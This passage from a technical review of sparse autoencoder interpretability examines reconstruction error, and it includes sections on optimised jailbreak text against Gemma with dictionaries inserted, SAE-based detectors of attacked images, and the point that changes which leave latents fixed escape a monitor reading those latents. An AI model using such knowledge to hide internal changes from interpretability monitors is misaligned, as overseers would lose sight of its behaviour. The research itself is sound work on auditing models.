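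The paper's experiments on the dictionary's settings are clearer. Text optimised against plain Gemma 2 9B succeeded 77.3% of the time on that model and 13.9% of the time when a dictionary was inserted at layer 20. The second rate rose with the number of active latents, from 0.9% with 11 active to 21.2% with 310. We would expect this if the attack worked through the reconstruction error, because the error is smaller when more latents are active.

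The same pattern could have other causes. Deleting the error may damage the model enough to disrupt the attack, and sparser dictionaries do more damage. At layer 5, the model with the dictionary complied with 12.2% of harmful requests without attack text, but with only 0.9% of those with it. If deleting the error had only removed the attack's effect, the two rates should be about the same, but the attack text made compliance less likely, perhaps because its reconstruction disrupted the model.

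Optimised attack text is also fragile. When Saiyed and colleagues moved text from one plain model to another, the first method's median success rate was 8.75%, so almost any change to the network might break it. A useful control would add random noise of the same length as the deleted error. If the noise stopped attacks as often as the dictionary did, the results would be weak evidence about what the error contains.

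When the attacker optimises against the model with the dictionary in place, a lower success rate may also mean that the search is harder. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the attack's final loss was 31% higher with the dictionary inserted, and successive gradients were much more similar, which, according to the paper, suggests that the search had stalled. A failed search doesn't show which part of the activation a successful attack would use.

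The measured size of the effect also depends on the judge. On a separate set of ready-made attack prompts, the average success rate was 23.2% without the dictionary and 16.0% with it, according to one automatic judge. According to a second judge, the rates were 44.8% and 41.4%, a difference within the margin of error.

Some attacks on language models work through the latents. When a dictionary's reconstruction replaces the whole activation at a layer, any attack that still succeeds must have passed through the reconstruction. With the denser dictionaries at layer 20, about one in five attempts still succeeded.

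### Latents that respond to ordinary image attacks

Latents do respond differently to attacked images than to clean ones, as we would expect if attacks on images usually act through the latents. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) reports an experiment on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that reads images and text together, using dictionaries with 32,768 latents, of which 64 fire on each token. The researchers picked the 256 latents that responded more to attacked images than to clean ones. They flagged an image if too many of these were active, with the cut-off set to flag about 2% of clean images. With three layers combined, the method caught 97% of attacked images from the same dataset and 96% from a different one.

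The chosen latents did not always carry over to other attacks. At the layer that passes visual information to the language model, latents chosen and tested on the same newer attack caught 95%, 86% and 79% of attacked images on three datasets. When the researchers chose the latents using an older attack, these figures fell to 35%, 58% and 30%. At the first layer of the vision encoder, they stayed at 91%, 98% and 83%. The misses show that two attacks can affect the same dictionary quite differently, even when neither is designed to evade it. They don't show that the full code stayed the same, because the 256 chosen latents are less than 1% of the dictionary and the others may have changed.

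The researchers also tested the size of the reconstruction error as a warning sign, but it differed negligibly between clean and attacked images. This fits with attacks that work mainly by changing the latents, but an attack could also change the error without noticeably changing its size. For example, adding a vector perpendicular to the existing error and a tenth as long increases the squared error by only 1%, while the effect on the output depends on the vector's direction.

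### Why ordinary attacks can't settle the question

None of these attacks was designed to keep the latents fixed. An ordinary attack is optimized only to change the output within some limit, so it may change the code even when a nearly as effective perturbation would not. In the three-latent example from earlier, the activation was $(2, 0, 0.2)$, the first latent read the first coordinate, and a later layer computed $4x_3 - x_1$. An ordinary attack limited to a push of length 0.7 would follow the gradient and add about $(-0.17, 0, 0.68)$. This raises the score by 2.89 and lowers the first latent from 2 to 1.83, so anyone comparing the codes would see a change. Yet the earlier push of $(0, 0, 0.7)$ raises the score by 2.8 without changing the code, so changing the first latent was hardly necessary.

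Now suppose the later layer computes $4x_1 + x_3$. An ordinary attack would put 94% of its effect through the first latent, and a swap would leave almost all of the effect in place, much like the CLIP results. A push along the third coordinate alone would also raise the score, without changing the code, but it would need to be about four times as long for the same effect and would work only until the third latent's slack ran out. We therefore can't tell from results like those for CLIP whether a network has no hidden route or has one that requires a longer push.

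The language-model results have the same limitation in the other direction. If attack success falls when the error is deleted, the attacks may have used the error, but this doesn't show that they could have worked without changing the latents. An attack that needs to change both the error and the latents would also fail when the error is deleted.

A designed test would be easier to run on images, using the short pixel steps described earlier. The test would compare the pixel change needed to alter the label while every latent at one layer is held fixed with the change needed in an ordinary attack on the same image. Suppose, for illustration, that the ordinary attack moves each pixel value by at most 2 steps out of 255. If holding the latents fixed raises that limit to 3, the dictionary misses changes that are nearly as easy to make as any other. If it raises the limit to 30, the picture would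 be visibly altered, and the sceptics could reasonably say that the dictionary covers the images people actually use. As with the name task, the test would also need a control that holds an equal number of random directions fixed.

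## Whether the model uses the reconstruction error on ordinary inputs

The simplest way to test whether the model uses the reconstruction error on ordinary text is to delete the error and measure how much its predictions change. This can be done without searching for an adversarial perturbation, but the result is hard to interpret because deleting almost anything from an activation changes the predictions a little.

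### Reconstructions against random vectors

The first clear measurement was on GPT-2 small, in March 2024. The experimenter used two million tokens of text and public dictionaries with about 24,600 latents, 32 for each of the activation's 768 dimensions. At one layer at a time, they replaced every activation with its reconstruction and computed the KL divergence from the model's normal predictions. As a control, they replaced each activation with a random vector at the same distance from the original as the reconstruction. In the residual stream, the reconstructions' KL was 2.2 to 4.5 times the control's, depending on the layer. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) later reran the comparison and found the same kind of gap.

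For dictionaries trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. This is less surprising because an attention output is one layer's contribution, while the residual stream contains the contributions of all earlier layers.

One possible culprit was the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes, which would be harmless for completeness if it were uniform. The experimenter tested this in both directions. Shortening the original activation to the reconstruction's length barely changed the predictions, and stretching the reconstruction to the original's length left the KL slightly higher than before. So the damage comes from the reconstruction pointing the wrong way. (This doesn't rule out latents that shrink by different amounts, which would also change the direction.)

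Another possibility was that errors at neighbouring tokens are similar and add up, while independent random vectors partly cancel. To test this, the experimenter replaced the activation only at token 32 in 16,000 texts and followed the predictions over the next 16 tokens. The KL fell for every kind of replacement, but the reconstruction's KL was still more than twice the control's at token 32 and, except in layer 11, at token 33. Build-up across tokens therefore isn't the main cause.

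The results also vary widely between tokens. For single tokens at layer 6, the experimenter compared the reconstruction with 500 random vectors at the same distance from the original activation. Some reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random vector, and others did far more than nearly all of them. Tokens with a large gap in damage at one layer tended to have a large gap at others, and the gap was no larger for rare tokens than for common ones. The model seems to depend on the error a lot in some contexts and hardly at all in others.

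The reconstruction error may contain information about a token's position in the text. GPT-2 small stores position in about 20 dimensions, so reconstructing it accurately could take about 20 active latents on every token. A dictionary that allows only a few active latents per token may not be able to include them all.

### Whether the random vector was a fair control

A random vector of this kind spreads its length evenly over all directions, unlike real activations, and the model may ignore many of the directions that real activations rarely use. If the later layers read only half of the dimensions, then on average half of a random vector's squared length has no effect on the output. For small changes, KL grows roughly with the square of the length, so the random vector would raise KL about half as much as an equally long change confined to the dimensions those layers read. This alone would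 produce a ratio of 2. A ratio of 4.5 would require the model to read only about 170 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, which is a strong assumption but not an absurd one.

Lee and Heimersheim built a control that avoids the problem. They generated random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, so that each direction varied as much as it does on text, and took the difference between two of them:

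$$d = x_1 - x_2.$$

They did the same with pairs of real activations. Earlier work had instead moved the activation $x$ under test towards another activation $x_1$, along $x_1 - x$. Lee and Heimersheim showed that this has a larger effect, apparently because it subtracts part of what $x$ contains. A reconstruction error doesn't necessarily do that, so comparing it with the older direction unfairly favoured the dictionary.

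With the new controls, the reconstructions' KL was generally close to that of the random substitutes. At layer 6 the two were nearly the same for dictionaries of several sparsities, but at other layers how closely they matched varied considerably, and Lee and Heimersheim do not explain why. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison on a larger model since.

The covariance-matched control explains why substituting the reconstruction changes GPT-2's predictions more than evenly spread noise of the same length does, but the change is just as large as before. Random vectors of the same length, in directions typical of real text, change the predictions about as much. If anything, this is evidence that the error lies along directions the model uses, since an error in unused directions would have had an effect closer to that of the evenly spread noise, or a smaller one. It isn't evidence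 that the error holds any particular information, because the vectors that match its effect are random.

Lee and Heimersheim also pushed activations different distances along the error's direction. For ordinary SAEs, a sparser dictionary's error is longer than a denser one's, and it also did more damage at equal length. We would expect this if a dictionary with fewer active latents has to leave out more of what the model represents.

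### How much change a model tolerates

Both controls leave open why models ignore some changes in the first place. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied this by moving gradually from one prompt's activation to another's. With $A$ and $B$ for the last-token activations of the two prompts after the first layer, and $F$ for the rest of the model run on the first prompt, they computed

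$$d(\alpha) = \|F(A) - F(A + \alpha(B - A))\|$$

for 50 values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. For "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "was in", the output hardly moved at first, jumped somewhere in the middle, and then hardly moved again. They conclude that the residual stream contains large stable regions with sharp boundaries. When the two prompts ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was close to a straight line, which they take to mean that both activations lie in one region.

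The jumps were sharper in larger models and later in training, and they were absent from untrained models. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma, the family that many of the public dictionaries were trained on.

If this picture is right, deleting the error leaves the model's prediction the same when the activation is deep inside a region, but an activation near a boundary may cross it, which changes the prediction abruptly. The average effect of deleting the error mixes these two cases. This would fit the wide spread across single tokens in the 2024 experiment, although nobody seems to have checked whether the most affected tokens are the ones near boundaries.

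Direction matters within these regions too. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations at an early layer and recorded the angle at which a late layer's activation had moved past a set threshold. They did this along single directions and along mixtures of two. To describe a mixture, take the push at which it crosses the threshold and split it into its parts along the two directions. Let $r_1$ be the first part divided by the push that the first direction needs on its own, and $r_2$ the same for the second. The measurements fit the curve

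$$r_1^{\,p} + r_2^{\,p} = 1.$$

When $p = 2$, a mixture of the two directions must be as large as a perturbation along either direction alone to have the same effect. When $p$ is above 2, the mixture must be larger, so the model is more sensitive to the pure directions.

The average exponent was 2.42 for differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and 2.28 (95% interval 2.14 to 2.47) for the 33 most active latents of a Gemma Scope dictionary. It was 2.03 for random directions and 2.05 for differences between randomly paired activations. The result for matched prompts held in six models from different families, but SAE latents were tested only in Gemma 2 9B.

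These exponents describe a small effect. If two directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture of them needs a push $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$ times as long to change the output as much, which is 4% longer at $p = 2.28$ and 6% longer at $p = 2.42$. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured only pairs, but if the same rule held for mixtures of many directions, the effect would grow. An even mixture of 100 would need a push 35% longer at $p = 2.3$. An error that consists of one or two missed latents would then change the output more than an equally long error spread across hundreds of directions.

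They call this selective tolerance "error correction", and they consider other explanations. For example, the model might pull any activation that strays from its usual range back towards it, without treating individual directions separately. They also caution that an exponent above 2 isn't enough to identify a direction that the model uses, because many of the directions they found by searching for the highest exponents didn't otherwise behave like meaningful features.

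### Copying the error into a circuit graph

Circuit graphs include the reconstruction error as error nodes and show how much it contributes to an output. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) trace feature circuits, which are graphs of the latents that cause an output on one input, to Marks and colleagues' work on sparse feature circuits and to Anthropic's circuit tracing. They note that Anthropic's version gives exact values for the direct effect of one latent on another if attention patterns and normalisation stay fixed.

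*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method, which uses transcoders. These are sparse dictionaries trained to predict a component's output from its input, in this case the output of an MLP block. In the cross-layer version, a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Replacing every MLP output with these predictions produces a "replacement model", which has no reconstruction error. Comparing it with the original model therefore shows the effect of removing the error from every MLP output at once.

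For an 18-layer language model, the replacement model with the largest dictionary (10 million latents) picked the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. To filter out easy tokens, Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts where the original was right with less than 80% confidence. This makes disagreement more likely, because a small shift in probability can change the top choice when the model is unsure. Errors also compound, because each layer receives activations altered by earlier replacements, and the transcoders were not trained on such activations. A 50% match is therefore compatible with a modest error at each layer, but the latents alone, read through this particular decoder, still reproduce only half of these predictions.

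Researchers can study a single prompt by building a local replacement model. They hold the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values on that prompt, and add back the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction as a constant. The local model then reproduces every activation and output of the original on that prompt exactly.

A transcoder with random latents would also match the model exactly once the experimenter had copied in its errors, though those errors would be larger, so the exact match is not evidence for the dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues compare their construction to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. Similarly, errors copied from one prompt would be wrong for another.

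This also makes the local model insensitive to these perturbations. If a perturbation changes the input to an MLP but none of the transcoder's latents, the real MLP's output may change, and the whole difference goes into the error. The local model adds the same prediction to the same stored error, so its MLP output doesn't change. The change to the input still travels through the residual stream and may affect latents at later layers. Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs by pushing activations along latents' directions. The responses generally agree qualitatively with the graphs, with some deviations, but these tests can't show what happens when no latent changes.

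An error node in the graph has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, even though the reconstruction error at layer 10 depends on the prompt just as the latents do. Anyone following a chain of causes backwards therefore has to stop when they reach an error node. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, report that in many cases there are too many error nodes to trace the circuits that matter.

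### What the scores measure

Two scores describe how much a graph depends on its error nodes. Both start by turning the edges into each node into shares of the total, ignoring signs. Here is a small graph with one input token, two latents, an early and a late error node, and one output:

| Edges into | From the token | From latent A | From latent B | From an error node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | none | 6 | −2 | 2 (late) |
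| Latent A | 9 | none | none | 1 (early) |
| Latent B | 5 | none | none | 5 (early) |

Latent A supplies 60% of the influence on the output, latent B supplies 20% and the late error node supplies 20%. Latent A gets 90% of its own influence from the token, which accounts for 54% of the total influence on the output. Latent B gets half of its influence from the token, which adds another 10%. The two error nodes therefore supply 36% of the total and the token supplies 64%, which gives a replacement score of 0.64.

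The completeness score gives partial credit. It is the share of each node's incoming influence that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over the nodes and weighted by how much each one influences the output:

$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.6 + 0.2} = 0.80.$$

Despite its name, this score doesn't measure completeness in the sense of the latents fixing the output.

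Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, report a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Their example graph, for the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', has a replacement score of 0.77. A gap between the two scores is natural because longer paths are more likely to include an error node. If every node took 5% of its influence from errors, the completeness score would be 0.95, but a four-step path would avoid the error nodes only $0.95^4 = 81\%$ of the time. So even with a completeness score of 0.95, roughly a fifth of the influence on the output can start at error nodes.

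The size of the error doesn't directly determine either score. The transcoders that Draye and colleagues trained leave 20–30% of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues found that adding a plain linear path to a GPT-2 transcoder lowered its reconstruction error without improving the replacement score. Fine-tuning the transcoders on the model's final predictions lowered the replacement model's KL divergence but didn't improve the score either. These measures therefore aren't interchangeable as estimates of how much the model relies on the error.

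Image generators seem to depend on the error more. In *DifFRACT* (2026), Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov trained 32 transcoders for FLUX.1[schnell], which turns text prompts into pictures by removing noise in a few steps. The model processes text and image patches in two parallel streams, and the transcoders cover both at 16 layers. As in the language-model work, each local replacement model includes stored errors. The graphs explain the score of a single latent, not a whole picture.

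For latents in the image stream, earlier latents supply 46% of the score that a graph explains, error nodes 30%, and the model's input embeddings 12%, with most of the rest lost to pruning. For latents in the text stream, earlier latents supply 84%. The 30% includes untraced influence as well as reconstruction error. Tracing every latent back to its causes would take too long, so Mazur and colleagues stop after a fixed number of steps and count the remaining influence in the same category.

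The latents were useful despite the large share of reconstruction error. When Mazur and colleagues suppressed a group of text latents for "cat" in the first two of the four denoising steps, the cat disappeared from 72.2% of the pictures. Suppressing the same latents in the last two steps never removed the cat.

All these shares leave out influence that works by changing the model's attention patterns, because the method holds those patterns fixed. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph, and they suspect that it acts mainly by changing where the model attends. A reconstruction error could act in the same way, and neither score would include that effect.

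### Using the error and depending on it alone

The reconstruction error can change the model's answer even when its share of the influence on the output is small. Suppose the output is the difference between two candidate tokens' scores, and the latents contribute +30 and −31 while the error contributes +2. The total is +1, so the first token scores higher. Without the error, the total is −1 and the second token scores higher. The error's share of the influence is 2 out of 63, or 3%, so the replacement score is 0.97 if all of the latents' influence traces back to the prompt.

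Hanna and Ameisen found something similar among latents. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", Qwen-3 14B has to choose between "a" and "an" before it can write "accountant". Latents that represent the planned word have only a modest share of the influence on that choice. Hanna and Ameisen think much of the rest comes from latents that promote both "a" and "an". Setting the planning latents to zero still lowered the probability of "an" where the model had been right, while zeroing randomly chosen active latents did so only occasionally. An error node with an equally modest share could in principle change such a choice too.

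Conversely, influence scores can count an error's contribution to a later latent even when removing it would barely change that latent. If a latent fires above a threshold of 2 and its pre-activation is 10, of which the error supplies 1, the error gets 10% of the influence, but deleting it leaves the latent firing at 9.

On ordinary inputs, deleting the error changes predictions by more than evenly spread noise does, the replacement model changes half of a set of uncertain predictions, and a fifth or more of the traced influence starts at error nodes. These results make it hard to argue that the error is only useless residue. They also answer part of the sceptics' objection about dormant pathways, because the later layers respond to at least some of the error on unmodified text. They don't show that an optimiser exploits the same directions that ordinary errors occupy. Comparing the two sets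 of directions would be an easy way to find out.

Even if the model uses the error, the code may still be complete, because the error could depend on the code. Suppose a model always represents "Paris" together with a small component for "capital city", and the dictionary reconstructs only the first. The later layers might use the second component constantly, and deleting it would hurt performance. But on ordinary text, an observer could still infer the component from the "Paris" latent, and a better decoder could restore it. The case that the code is missing information is stronger when the error varies between inputs whose codes match. Engels and colleagues separate the part of the error that a linear function of the activation can predict from the part that it can't. This bears on how much a different dictionary could recover, but not directly on whether the code already determines the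 error.

The mixed runs described earlier could address the remaining question if they combined two ordinary prompts, A and B, with different answers. The model would run on $\hat{x}_A + e_B$, A's reconstruction plus B's error, at every position. If the model still gives A's answer, the latents carry the difference between the two answers, even if the error influences both. If it gives B's answer, the error alone carries enough information to determine the answer.

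The model might also give neither answer. This result would be hard to interpret, because no text produces the mixed activation, and that alone may disrupt the model's output. Using prompts of the same length that differ in one word would reduce that risk, as would a control that adds an error from an unrelated prompt.

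## Whether larger or differently built dictionaries would close the gap

Even if today's models depend on the reconstruction error, better dictionaries might eventually make it too small to matter. Whether they can depends on what the error consists of. One view is that it is mostly concepts the dictionary hasn't learned yet, so more latents and better training will shrink it. The other is that part of each activation isn't a sum of a few directions, so some error will remain at any dictionary size.

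### Unlearned latents or structure that no latent fits

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) repeats an example from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could name every London borough when asked, but a dictionary with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of them. The directions for the other boroughs presumably ended up in the error. Engels and colleagues cite related evidence that dictionaries learn the members of a group, such as cities or chemical elements, predictably, depending on how often each occurs. If so, a larger dictionary would learn the rarer concepts.

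The best-known evidence that larger dictionaries would not fully close the gap comes from Gao and colleagues. They plotted reconstruction error against dictionary size and found that a falling curve plus a constant fitted best, which implies that the error levels off above zero. They suggested that activations contain a denser component, something like random noise, that a small number of latents cannot reconstruct.

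To find out what the error contains, Engels and colleagues split it in two. They fitted the matrix $B$ that best predicts the error from the activation,

$$e = Bx + u,$$

where $Bx$ is the linear part of the error and $u$, the nonlinear part, is whatever the matrix fails to predict. They did this for 329 public dictionaries on two Gemma models and a Llama model, using 150,000 activations to fit each matrix and 97,000 others to test it. The linear part accounted for about half of the error vector's variance, with a range of 15% to 72%. A separate fit, from the activation to the error's squared length, explained over 90% of the variation according to their headline figure, and 70–95% across the full set.

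Latents that the dictionary hasn't learned would make part of its error a linear function of the activation. Suppose an activation has three coordinates and the dictionary covers only the first two. The error is then the third coordinate, and a matrix that keeps this coordinate and drops the others predicts the error perfectly. Adding a latent for the third coordinate would remove the error.

The linear part shrank as dictionaries grew. But in the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear part stayed about the same across dictionaries that differed in size by orders of magnitude, as long as the number of active latents was the same. In four other layers, the nonlinear part shrank somewhat as dictionaries grew, though those layers have few dictionaries to compare.

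This flat part counts against the expectation that size alone would close the gap, but it isn't clearly evidence of structure that latents can't express. Engels and colleagues treat the error as the sum of three things: concepts that have no latent, a dense component of the activation, and the dictionary's mistakes on concepts it does have, such as a slightly wrong direction or value. They suspect that the flat part is mostly these mistakes, and that a dense component would appear in the linear part.

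They checked this on artificial activations built from a real dictionary's latents and mixed with known amounts of noise. Noise in the activation correlated with their estimate of the dense component at 0.98, and noise in the reconstruction correlated with the nonlinear part at 0.90. The two cross-correlations were only 0.10 and 0.14. The method didn't work as expected when they built the activations from random directions, so the conclusion depends on the model's concepts being arranged roughly like the dictionary's latents.

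Engels and colleagues kept the decoder fixed and replaced the encoder with a slower search that picks latents and values afresh for each activation. This cut the total error by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part, which stays flat as dictionaries grow, almost unchanged. That part therefore probably comes from the decoder directions, or from the assumption that a few fixed directions are enough, rather than from the encoder choosing latents badly.

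The linear part isn't easy to learn either. A new dictionary trained only on the linear part still failed to explain 54% of its variance, compared with 59% for a dictionary trained on the nonlinear part. Adding either part back to the reconstruction recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to that part's size.

Linearly predictable error can still contain information missing from the latents, because the prediction uses the whole activation. In the three-coordinate example, the error is entirely linear, and the third coordinate can take any value without changing a latent. So the part of the error that future dictionaries could most easily absorb is also a part that perturbations can now change freely without changing the latents.

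The code's completeness depends more on how much of the error it determines. Engels and colleagues found that, on the dictionary they tested, the reconstruction alone predicts 50% of the variance in the nonlinear part of the error. They warn that this figure may be somewhat misleading, because the nonlinear part contains the reconstruction by definition ($u = x - \hat{x} - Bx$). Someone who has the code can still compute $\hat{x}$ and correct for the half of the variance that it predicts.

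### Concepts that lie on curves

Concepts with a continuous range of values are the best evidence for structure that single directions don't fit. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied activations in Llama 3.1 8B for concepts such as days, years, temperatures and colours. The activations lay along smooth curves and surfaces, which they call manifolds. Moving an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed the model's output smoothly, so a position between two values on the curve affects the output.

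A sparse dictionary can miss changes in a concept whose values lie on a circle. Suppose the circle has radius 1, the dictionary has four latents that point at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and only the latent with the largest score stays active. Points at 20° and −20° both give the first latent a value of 0.94 and leave the others at zero. The two points differ only in the reconstruction error, which is +0.34 along the 90° direction for the first and −0.34 for the second.

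With 40 evenly spaced latents, points that share a code are at most 0.16 apart, compared with up to 1.4 for four latents. This distance shrinks as the dictionary grows but never reaches zero. Letting two latents fire closes the gap even with only four latents. The point at 20° then activates the latents at 0° and 90°, the point at −20° activates those at 0° and 270°, and both reconstructions are exact. The gap in this example therefore comes from allowing only one active latent, not from the curve itself.

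Real dictionaries fall in between. Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of dictionary on one layer of the Llama model, with 64 to 256 active latents. Rebuilding a curve took many more latents than the curve has dimensions. To represent calendar years, most dictionaries learned some latents for the last digit, which fire every ten years, and others for the decade. In artificial data with 48 known shapes, a compact group of latents captured a shape best when about four latents were active per input.

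Bhalla and colleagues argue that a dictionary with good reconstruction must preserve the curve, so the information is intact but badly organised. That holds only up to the reconstruction error, which could be nearly 15% of the variance, since they kept every dictionary that explained more than 85%. The missing part could include positions between latents, as in the circle example. They also propose a method that groups latents by whether they fire together or exclude one another. It recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurement. Grouping makes the code easier to read but doesn't change it, so any perturbation that leaves the latents the same stays hidden.

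### What a smaller error does to hidden changes

The number of dimensions open to a latent-preserving change depends mainly on how many latents are active, so a better dictionary with the same number of active latents leaves about as many. It can shorten distances, though. Two real inputs with the same code differ only in their errors, so

$$\|x' - x\| = \|e' - e\| \le \|e\| + \|e'\|.$$

If no real input has an error longer than $r$, two real inputs with the same code are never more than $2r$ apart. Reducing the largest error therefore lowers the limit on how much real inputs can differ while sharing a code.

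Reducing the average error doesn't give the same guarantee. Like the average KL, the average error can be low even when a few values are very large. Error length also scales with the square root of the FVU, so cutting the FVU by a third makes a typical error only about 18% shorter. Even a perfect score on real inputs guarantees nothing about activations that someone edits directly, as in the earlier example of the one-latent dictionary and the dormant pathway.

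Larger dictionaries seem to have high error in mostly the same contexts as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues could predict a larger dictionary's squared error on a token well by multiplying a smaller dictionary's squared error on that token by a constant. An auditor or an attacker can therefore save compute by using a small dictionary to look for risky contexts.

### Better use of the same latents

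O'Neill and colleagues at Parsed trained JumpReLU dictionaries on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B using text from a single domain, about 195,000 medical questions and answers. With the same number of active latents, these dictionaries explained about 15–20% more of the variance than the general ones in Gemma Scope. The general dictionary had latents for words such as "often" and "get", while the medical ones had latents for infectious mononucleosis and taste sensations.

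If the variance explained rose from 75% to 90%, for example, a typical error vector would be about 37% shorter. A smaller share of the remaining error was linearly predictable, which fits the idea that specialised training learns latents the dictionary had missed and leaves the errors the dictionary itself introduces. The paper doesn't make clear whether the nonlinear part grew or only became a larger share of a smaller error.

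The comparison favours the medical dictionaries because it tests the general ones on medical text. Training also used 49 million of the collection's roughly 50 million tokens, which left little unseen text from the same sources for testing. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn everything it needs for its domain. They show a smaller error, but they don't test whether the model still uses what the dictionary fails to capture. It is also easier to make a dictionary complete for a narrower set of inputs. A hospital system that reads only clinical notes might receive only such inputs, but an attacker who can type anything can supply others.

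Delisle and Tan address a different waste of capacity. In the models they studied, a single direction $v$ carries most of the variance. On tokens with extreme values, standard dictionaries in three models used about 63 of their 64 active latents to reconstruct this direction. They remove it before training by subtracting $(v \cdot x)\,v$ from each centred activation $x$, and add it back to the reconstruction.

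In Qwen-2.5-7B, this cut the error outside the dominant direction by 33.9%, from 33% of the variance there to about 22%. Almost all of the reduction remained when the extra coefficient was counted as one of the 64. In the other models, the reduction was only 0.8–4.9%. The remedy fixes a serious flaw in some dictionaries, but all of them still have substantial error.

The method also changes which movements leave the latents unchanged. An activation can now move along the dominant direction without changing any latent. The reconstruction still moves, because the method adds the coefficient $v \cdot x$ back, so that coefficient has to count as part of the code. A monitor that reads only the named latents would not detect changes along a direction that carries most of the variance and that these models use to direct attention.

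Removing the dominant direction could also make experiments that hold chosen latents fixed more repeatable. In the five most affected models, 87–96% of the 50 most important latents had no close match in a second dictionary trained from a different random start. An experimenter who selects latents by importance would therefore hold a largely different set fixed with each dictionary. With the dominant direction removed, 73–99.5% of the top 50 had a match.

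### Training a dictionary to notice small changes

Balogh trains the dictionary to respond to particular changes in the input, which none of these methods does. At each training step he samples some of his sentence pairs and adds the Gini coefficient of their code movements to the loss, which penalises the dictionary for responding strongly to some pairs and weakly to others.

The weakest fifth of relative movements rose by 0.056 in GPT-2, 0.130 in Gemma 2 and 0.132 in Qwen 2.5, and reconstruction of ordinary text did not get materially worse. Movements also rose on 72 kinds of change not used in training. Two other dictionary designs, JumpReLU and an objective that favours short descriptions, changed the same measure by less than 0.001. In Qwen, the AUROC of a probe that detects negation from the code rose from 0.85 to 0.91.

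Other results suggest that the latents move more without carrying much more information. The weakest fifth of movements, measured relative to how far the activation moved, fell by 0.16, 0.15 and 0.11 in the three models. In GPT-2, the weakest movements of the reconstruction rose by only 0.0004, so the extra movement in the latents hardly affects the reconstruction. On negated findings in X-ray reports, Qwen's weakest pairs moved further relative to the code's length but less in absolute terms, so the codes had become shorter.

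The penalty also raised Qwen's reconstruction error on the X-ray sentence pairs about sixfold, from 0.006–0.008 to 0.040–0.044, which leaves more room for an effect to pass through the error. Classifiers reading dose values from the code got slightly worse in all three models, by 0.04 to 0.16. Balogh interprets such cases as ones where the standard code had no room to improve, and he doesn't treat an even response as proof that a distinction is readable.

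The penalty only covers the changes sampled for training. It adjusts the encoder so that those changes move the latents, but changes in other directions can leave the latents the same as easily as before. A stricter version would search during training for changes that alter the model's output but not the latents, and penalise the dictionary for each one it finds. An auditor or attacker would run the same kind of search.

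### Changing what the dictionary has to explain

Training a model to resist attacks might also make it easier to describe. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, compared versions of the image classifier ResNet18 trained against attacks of different strengths. At the same number of active latents, dictionaries reconstructed the more robust versions better. Gorton and Lewis attribute this to robust models packing fewer overlapping features into each layer, which leaves a dictionary less to describe.

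Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, found a similar but much smaller effect in a language model. He trained two copies of GPT-2 small further from the same starting point, one normally and one to be robust to small, optimised changes to its token embeddings. Dictionaries with 12,288 latents, about 32 of them active, had a 2.65% lower squared error on the robust model. On the name task from Wang and colleagues, 1,196 latents were active at the relevant positions in the robust model, compared with 1,612 in the normally trained one.

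Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of another change that would make reconstruction easier. But robust training might concentrate the variance in fewer directions, which a dictionary could rebuild with fewer latents whether or not features overlap less. This fits Elimadi's results, in which the variance across directions fell off faster the more robust the model was. He treats the faster falloff as further evidence of a simpler representation, but it could also be the whole reason for the better score.

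Any protection against hidden changes would probably come from the model, not the dictionary. An attack raised the robust model's loss by 0.36, 78% less than the 1.64 for the normal model, while the length of the dictionary's error was little more than 1% smaller. A model that responds less to small pushes should also respond less to those that leave the latents fixed, though neither study tested this. A robust model is also a different model, so we learn little about the original from a good description of it. In Elimadi's experiment, the robust model was clearly worse at a second task, which requires giving a later year than the one in the prompt.

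Another proposal is to decompose the network's parameters instead of its activations. Dan Braun and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2025, attribution-based parameter decomposition. It writes the network's weights as a sum of components,

$$W = \sum_c P_c,$$

and trains the components so that only a few matter on any one input. Each should also be as simple as possible. If the sum is exact, no weights are left over, so the description has no reconstruction error in the sense used here.

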